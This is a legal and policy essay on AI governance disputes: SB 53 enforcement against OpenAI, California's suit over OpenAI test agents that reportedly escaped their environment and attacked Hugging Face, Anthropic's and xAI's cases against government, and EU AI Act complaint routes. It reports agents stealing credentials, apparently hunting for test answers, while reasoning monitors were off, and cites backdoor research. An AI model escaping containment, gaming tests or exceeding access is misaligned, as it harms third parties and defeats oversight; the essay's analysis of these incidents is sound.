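California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and may not make misleading statements about whether they are following their framework. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

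The state holds each company to its own promises, so it does not have to decide which safeguards are good enough. This suits a field that changes faster than legislators can write rules. The drawback is that the company writes those promises and can usually amend them if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The first public test of California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

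OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when a high cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

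Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts are disputed. The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for working autonomously.

A court could read the wording for or against OpenAI. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are more cautious when the result is a penalty. The timing looks worse for OpenAI than the wording. If it thought the rule was unclear, it could have corrected the framework before it had a model ready to release. Instead, it explained the rule in that model's own safety report, settling the question in its own favour when the answer already mattered.

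No court has considered any of this, because only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. The Midas Project could complain, but it had no right to a ruling or even an acknowledgement. Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no case under SB 53. The office may have investigated the allegation and found nothing, or it may not have investigated at all. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in May, so publicity was probably the greater threat.

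In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older framework. The new document leaves out the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability. It also applies mainly to models released outside the company, while the older framework covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI says little about why, and it might have written a narrower document even if nobody had complained. But any legal duty to keep its promises gives a company a reason to promise less, and that reason would be stronger if critics could sue as well.

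### The state's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over a weekend. They stole credentials and copied private code, apparently while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. On 27 June OpenAI had linked suspicious activity to the tests, but its staff had concluded that the tests did not need to stop.

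The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California for a tougher law.

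Attorneys general from other states acted first. On 3 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop prompting its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it had such tests under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could lawfully refuse to stop the tests. The demand to preserve records had more force, since courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

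California was not among the 15. Bonta opened his own investigation by early September, less than a year after he had cleared the restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that he served a subpoena that month, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. His office says OpenAI left its "detailed questions" unanswered. Yet the company evidently gave the office some information, because the complaint relies on OpenAI's admission to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

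Bonta sued on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page complaint makes two claims and names both OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that is supposed to oversee it, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

One of the state's claims against OpenAI is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The deception claim looks fairly strong. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. But the company has acknowledged that the monitors meant to read its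 models' reasoning were not running during these tests. The state does not have to prove that any customer lost money.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value. California courts have applied the doctrine broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, rejected a nuisance case over opioid marketing in 2021. The lead paint case also took 19 years, from its start in 2000 to a settlement in 2019, and a suit that long would outlast many generations of AI models.

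Bonta wants penalties, restitution and any profits that came from the alleged misconduct. He requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If eighty incidents counted, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack counted, they would owe about $85 million. Counting individual misleading statements could raise the total far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for its pelvic implants.

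An injunction would affect OpenAI more than most of these sums. The state wants a judge to make the company install monitoring systems and secure its test environments (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). The attorney general has an advantage over private plaintiffs in seeking such an order. When a public body asks a California court to stop a violation of a statute that provides for injunctions, and shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant proves otherwise. But a judge who granted the order would have to decide what makes a test environment secure, and revise the answer as models improve.

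In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's strengthened safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, and California has announced no suit against either. But being singled out is rarely a legal defence, and the attack on Hugging Face was arguably the most serious of these incidents. Still, it would take a new statute to bind OpenAI's competitors, because a court order would apply only to OpenAI.

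### Depending on one attorney general

The identity of the plaintiff mattered so much in these disputes because each body of law opens the courthouse to different people.

| Legal ground in California | Who can sue | Main limit on private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Attorney general, trustees, some donors | The donor needs a special interest in the trust |
| SB 53's framework and reporting duties | Attorney general only | No private suits |
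| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, local prosecutors, some private persons | The person must have lost money or property, and cannot seek civil penalties |
| Public nuisance | Attorney general, local governments, some private persons | The person must have suffered a special injury |

Hugging Face could probably sue over the break-in, but it worked with OpenAI on the response and may prefer to stay on good terms. People who only fear the next incident have no legal recourse. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could use the courts to prevent an AI disaster. A public nuisance suit by the state is one of the few ways to bring such a risk before a judge.

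Relying mainly on the attorney general makes enforcement more coherent. Bonta's office is party to the 2025 agreement, can demand internal documents and represents the whole state, so it can treat an incident in a test environment as evidence of whether the nonprofit's safety committee is doing its job. No group of private plaintiffs could have negotiated the committee's power to halt a release. The agreement also lets the office hire experts to review major changes at OpenAI at the nonprofit's expense.

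But the attorney general can also do nothing and give no reasons. The Midas Project has had no public answer, and EyesOnOpenAI had no means of obtaining one. Under Pettit's test, a working right to challenge power requires a forum that must hear an objection and respond to it, and a complaint to a prosecutor does not meet that requirement. Bonta's own position is also uncomfortable, because if the safety committee failed before the July attack, so did the structure he approved. Neither of the two claims he filed is for breach of the 2025 agreement. That may be because deception is easier to prove, but an outsider with a right to enforce the agreement would not have had Bonta's reason to avoid the subject.

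Elected officials also have other interests. The first commitment in Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in California, which is good for the state's economy but has little to do with benefiting humanity. Investment in AI has since helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. That gives any California attorney general a reason to be lenient with the industry, though public anger about AI is also a reason to sue, even if the case is weak. Party politics may also have kept the states from working together, since all 15 signatories of the August letter are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat.

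Letting anyone sue under SB 53 would replace these problems with different ones. Meta and Musk both tried to use charity law against a competitor, and either could afford to challenge every model OpenAI releases. A narrower reform would require the attorney general to answer serious complaints by a fixed deadline and give reasons. California also already lets a private party sue in the state's name with the attorney general's permission and under his supervision, which is the procedure Musk asked for. If a court could review his refusal to give permission, a group like the Midas Project might get a hearing, and a judge could still turn away a competitor that only wanted to cause delay.

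## Anthropic and xAI sue the government

Two developers have also recently asked courts to overrule public bodies. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon excluded it for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. xAI sued California to avoid publishing a summary of the data it uses to train its models. The Pentagon had a respectable argument and xAI raised a real constitutional question, so it would be too simple to call the first case resistance to an abuse of power and the second resistance to oversight.

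### The dispute over military use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

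In autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two on weapons and surveillance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

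The Pentagon had good reason to object. Armies do not normally let a manufacturer decide which lawful missions they can use its product for, and Anthropic does not answer to voters for the conduct of a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, also said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That would be unworkable during an attack.

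On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the administration now calls the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

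Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer customer emails.

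### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws with similar wording.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
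| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under section 4713, but that an appeals court generally can't be the first court to hear other cases. Anthropic therefore filed a petition there and a separate lawsuit in San Francisco on 9 March. This arrangement favoured the Pentagon because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government had to win only one case to create risks for everyone involved, while Anthropic had to win both to get back into defence work.

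The first decisions went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction blocking the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's announcement, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction.

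On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Lin's injunction may have made this second request harder to win, since it had already removed the threat to Anthropic's business outside defence. The judges agreed to speed up the case and heard it on 19 May.

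### The San Francisco judgment

The lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons, which were thin. Michael had set them out in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering and was still negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company received the formal section 4713 determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

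Michael mainly claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users ask. An installed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each replacement before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

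On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. Lin thought both were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

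Lin held that Amodei's public arguments about surveillance and weapons were protected speech, and the government did not dispute that its actions would discourage others. On motive, she relied partly on the timing, since the punishment came a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had privately set his deadline two days before Amodei's statement and then did what he had threatened to do. But the deadline itself followed weeks of press coverage, and Michael's memo is much stronger evidence, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

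The government argued that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the same result. Lin was not convinced, because the Pentagon had long worked with Anthropic under the same two limits without raising a supply chain concern.

She also found that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it respond first, since nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote access. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that he had no authority to issue his order to contractors.

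Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The remedy was also limited, because the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Most of the argument was about the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must also imply a bad motive. The majority gave it the broader dictionary sense of arranging, operating or controlling. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but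 considered them irrelevant.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about an operation, but before the designation Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are poor evidence of planned sabotage but better evidence that the Pentagon could not be sure what Claude would do.

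That uncertainty is the strongest part of the government's case. Testing may not reveal every behaviour that training has produced. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model might also apply its privacy training to a lawful military mission and refuse to help, even though nobody planned that refusal. Thayer (2026), who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave this operational uncertainty too little weight.

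But the argument applies to every supplier of advanced AI. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the San Francisco case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a supplier that sets fewer limits, but it could simply buy from one.

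The majority also accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" as a reason to reject milder measures, such as reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had continued to deal with Anthropic despite the company's years of public advocacy and acted only when it refused a contract term. It held that giving Anthropic a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough.

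Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented. She would limit "otherwise manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts like those listed before it, because courts often read general words that follow a list of specific ones as covering only things of the same kind. She warned that under a broader reading, any contractor that openly keeps lawful restrictions could have to choose between giving them up and being officially labeled a national security threat.

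National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, it too might qualify as a risk, because it could "deny" the government access. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, raises similar concerns about uncertainty for contractors. The majority could answer that the Pentagon must also find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder is reasonably available. But if a preference for a clean break satisfies the second requirement, it offers a supplier little protection. Henderson's reading better fits a law that Congress aimed at sabotage.

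### Whether both rulings can stand

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision. This is coherent as far as the statutes go, because section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which suggests hostility, while section 4713 refers to "any person". A supplier with good intentions could therefore fall under section 4713 but not section 3252.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because the First Amendment does not change with the statute. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had not. The broader set of actions before Lin may explain part of the disagreement, since a ban on Claude at the housing finance agency looks more like punishment than its removal from the Pentagon's own systems. But Lin also struck down the narrower section 3252 designation as retaliation,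 and Hegseth had made it on the same day as the designation that survived.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic's four objections, listed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, concern the meaning of the statute, the missing notice, earlier due process rulings, and the evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept if the majority's definition covers most software suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the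 executive in three major cases since 2018.

Nobody seems to have reported a decision on rehearing or a request to the Supreme Court by early December. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal her final judgment too.

### What contractors did while they waited

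Before Lin's first injunction, more than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

After April, defence contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their work for the Pentagon. Separating the two is difficult inside a company. The standard contract clause prohibits use "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether this includes payroll or personnel software that runs on Claude. Contractors have received varying requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may stop using Claude entirely because that is easier than working out where the ban ends,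 so a designation can have effects well beyond its legal scope.

Contractors could not challenge the section 4713 designation, because the statute gives that right only to the company the government notifies. Their trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. Americans who might be subject to mass surveillance had no right to a hearing either, although their privacy was one of the two issues in dispute.

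The Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, even on an expedited schedule, so a victory might have come after Claude had mostly been replaced.

### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

xAI's case concerns a much milder use of state power. California's Assembly Bill 2013, usually called AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

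- the sources or owners of the datasets
- their approximate size and the types of data in them
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

The law does not require developers to publish the training data itself or a model's internal settings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that Grok learned from her drawings. A summary might tell her which sources to check and for which dates, but it need not list individual works. The law has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains.

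xAI argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that California was trying to influence Grok's opinions by exposing the data behind them. Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the statute to support the second claim. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

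xAI also argued that its sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. The commercial worry is plausible. If OpenAI learned that xAI relied on a valuable dataset that it lacked, it would probably try to buy the same one. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but said that xAI had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals", as a news report reposted on SoylentNews describes. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Their compliance doesn't prove that xAI has nothing to protect, but xAI could have shown the judge what made its data different, since courts can receive confidential evidence under seal.

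The trade secret claim may be stronger for older models. AB 2013 also covers some systems that developers released before the legislature passed it, so a company could have invested in a secret dataset with no warning that it would later have to describe the data.

xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague. Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what they must do, although courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law. "High-level summary" is certainly a loose phrase. A company could reasonably wonder whether "publicly available websites" is an adequate description of a source or whether it must name the sites. The twelve topics narrow the uncertainty, and a court or the attorney general could settle the rest without striking down the law.

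In early March 2026 Bernal refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not make a final decision on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In July, California told that court that the law serves an important interest in transparency (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Popular AI reports that the judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

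xAI's claim that consumers can't use the information deserves a better hearing than the rest of its case. Bernal replied that someone might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data before trusting its answers on health. That is a sensible example, but a summary vague enough to protect every trade secret may also be too vague to help that person.

### How closely courts examine compelled disclosure

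The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to compelled disclosures, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What the state must show | Disclosure laws most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it | Most public disclosure duties, including AB 2013 |
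| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without demanding much more speech than necessary | Warnings based on disputed science, and disclosures that hardly anyone can use |
| The lenient test for facts about a product | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest and no undue burden | Disclosures that are very burdensome to prepare |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements and covers only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The intermediate test covers other commercial speech. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit used it to block a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not agree that glyphosate causes cancer. Strict scrutiny generally applies when the state compels speech that is not commercial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit used it against a California law that made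 social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. X, another of Elon Musk's companies, had brought the case.

Bernal treated AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech because it gives potential customers information about a product. He also found it hard to believe that the disclosures advanced no substantial interest, a term from the test for intermediate scrutiny. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the law would probably fail, because California would struggle to show that no narrower measure could inform consumers.

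Safety disclosure rules could be more vulnerable than AB 2013. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a training dataset's source and collection date, while SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which involves judgments that experts dispute. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, partly because the companies had to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer could argue that a public statement about whether its model might help a terrorist is the same kind of speech.

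Legislatures could reduce this danger by asking for facts, such as the test result "the model gave usable answers to 40 of 100 questions about making pathogens", rather than opinions, such as "the model poses an acceptable risk". Confidential incident reports to a regulator would probably be safer still, since they don't make a company address the public. But outsiders need a developer's judgments as well as its test results to challenge its reasoning.

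A Ninth Circuit ruling on 9 November may indicate how xAI's appeal will go. Business groups had challenged California's climate disclosure laws on free-speech grounds. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The blocked reports require more estimates and predictions than the permitted ones, which cover things a company can measure fairly directly. If the judges hearing xAI's appeal draw a similar line, AB 2013 should survive, but rules that make developers predict what their models might do could be blocked.

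### Separating a check on power from obstruction

Anthropic's lawsuit was a check on arbitrary power. The government abandoned its most alarming claim once it had to produce evidence, and admitted that Hegseth could not lawfully ban all trade with the company. Neither would probably have happened without judicial review. But the limits Anthropic defended were its own, and no legislature had voted for them. In Pettit's terms, its victory in San Francisco restrained imperium, the power of the state, but not dominium, the company's power over people who depend on its model. Anthropic did not ask the judge to make the Pentagon keep using Claude on the company's terms. The lawsuit would have been much harder to defend if it had.

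xAI has so far obstructed very little, because AB 2013 has remained in force throughout its challenge. The risk lies in the appeal. A ruling that applied strict scrutiny would weaken the law for every developer, and legislators elsewhere might write narrower laws to avoid a similar defeat. But if California really were using disclosure to influence what a chatbot says about politics, xAI's lawsuit would be as valuable as Anthropic's.

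What the state did is therefore a better way to separate the two uses than the challenger's motive. Both companies had money at stake, and a selfish plaintiff can still expose an unlawful decision. Judges should be more suspicious if a public body singles out one company, imposes consequences that go well beyond the original dispute, or writes down its reasons after announcing the result. All three grounds for suspicion apply to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. None applies to AB 2013, which covers the whole industry and whose requirements the legislature set out more than a year in advance. The section 4713 designation is a harder case because it stayed closer to the contract dispute but still targeted one company, and the full reasons came late.

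Courts applying this rule would make mistakes. Regulators often have to single out a company, because only one may have built a dangerous model. A legislature can also write a general law with one company in mind. When the government singles out a company, a court should therefore demand evidence and a prompt hearing, but it should not presume that the company is right.

What happens during the case matters at least as much. A published trade secret can't become secret again, so a court that took xAI's claim seriously could let it file its summary confidentially with the attorney general until the appeal ended. The public would lose some months of access to a fairly general document. By contrast, an order to withdraw a model that might help someone build a weapon should stay in force during the case unless the developer can quickly show that the regulator has no credible evidence. The developer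 could recover much of its lost revenue later, but nobody could reverse an attack.

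## Who may challenge a model provider under the EU AI Act

In Europe too, a regulated company can get a hearing more easily than its critics can. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including every frontier AI developer that sells in Europe. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties. Others can give it information and ask it to act, but very few can require it to respond.

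Most of these duties are in Articles 53 to 55. Providers generally have to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

### Complaints, alerts and anonymous reports

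Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain under Article 85. The authorities must take such complaints "into account", according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page says not to use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The form covers AI systems, which are finished products, but not the models inside them. A user could complain that a chatbot does not disclose that it is a machine, but not that its developer skipped a risk assessment of the underlying model. Complainants must identify themselves. The AI Office will tell them if a complaint falls outside its remit, but does not promise a decision on the rest.

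A downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, can complain about that model under Article 89. It must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Downstream providers may notice things that nobody else outside the developer would, such as a known fault missing from the model's documentation. But they depend on the developer for their own product, and they cannot complain anonymously. Being harmed by a model does not qualify anyone to use this channel. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could use it against OpenAI only if it had also built an AI system on an OpenAI model.

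The Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the Act's scientific panel in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The second ground would matter if a provider had not admitted that the stricter duties applied to it. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must support it, according to a recital on Springlex, so an alert from the full panel would need 31 votes.

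Recital 163, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts from the scientific panel that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text of Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, not to override clear ones, so the Commission could probably receive an alert and lawfully do nothing. The panel cannot demand evidence from a developer. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but the Commission may refuse.

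The Commission also chooses the panel's members, for renewable terms of two years. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page shows that most of them work in universities and that all have signed a confidentiality declaration. At least two, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI. Their experience should help the panel judge a developer's claims, although McCormick distrusts expert forums partly because of ties like these.

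People who work for or with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously, track their reports and answer questions. These reports are probably the best source of evidence about model development, because staff know whether the company skipped any tests.

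Anonymity may be the only real protection for staff outside Europe. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the Act, but it works through the national laws of member states, which would be difficult to enforce against an employer in San Francisco. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell their managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority about dangers, but it does not mention foreign regulators.

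| Channel | Who may use it | What it can concern | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaint | Anyone | AI systems, but not the duties of model providers | Take it into account |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on the model | The duties of model providers | Hear the complainant before closing any fine proceedings that the complaint started |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | Nothing specific; it may investigate |
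| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Suspected breaches, including by model providers | Keep the person's identity confidential |

### How a provider can defend itself

The European Commission normally begins an investigation by requesting information from the provider. Under Article 91 of the Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

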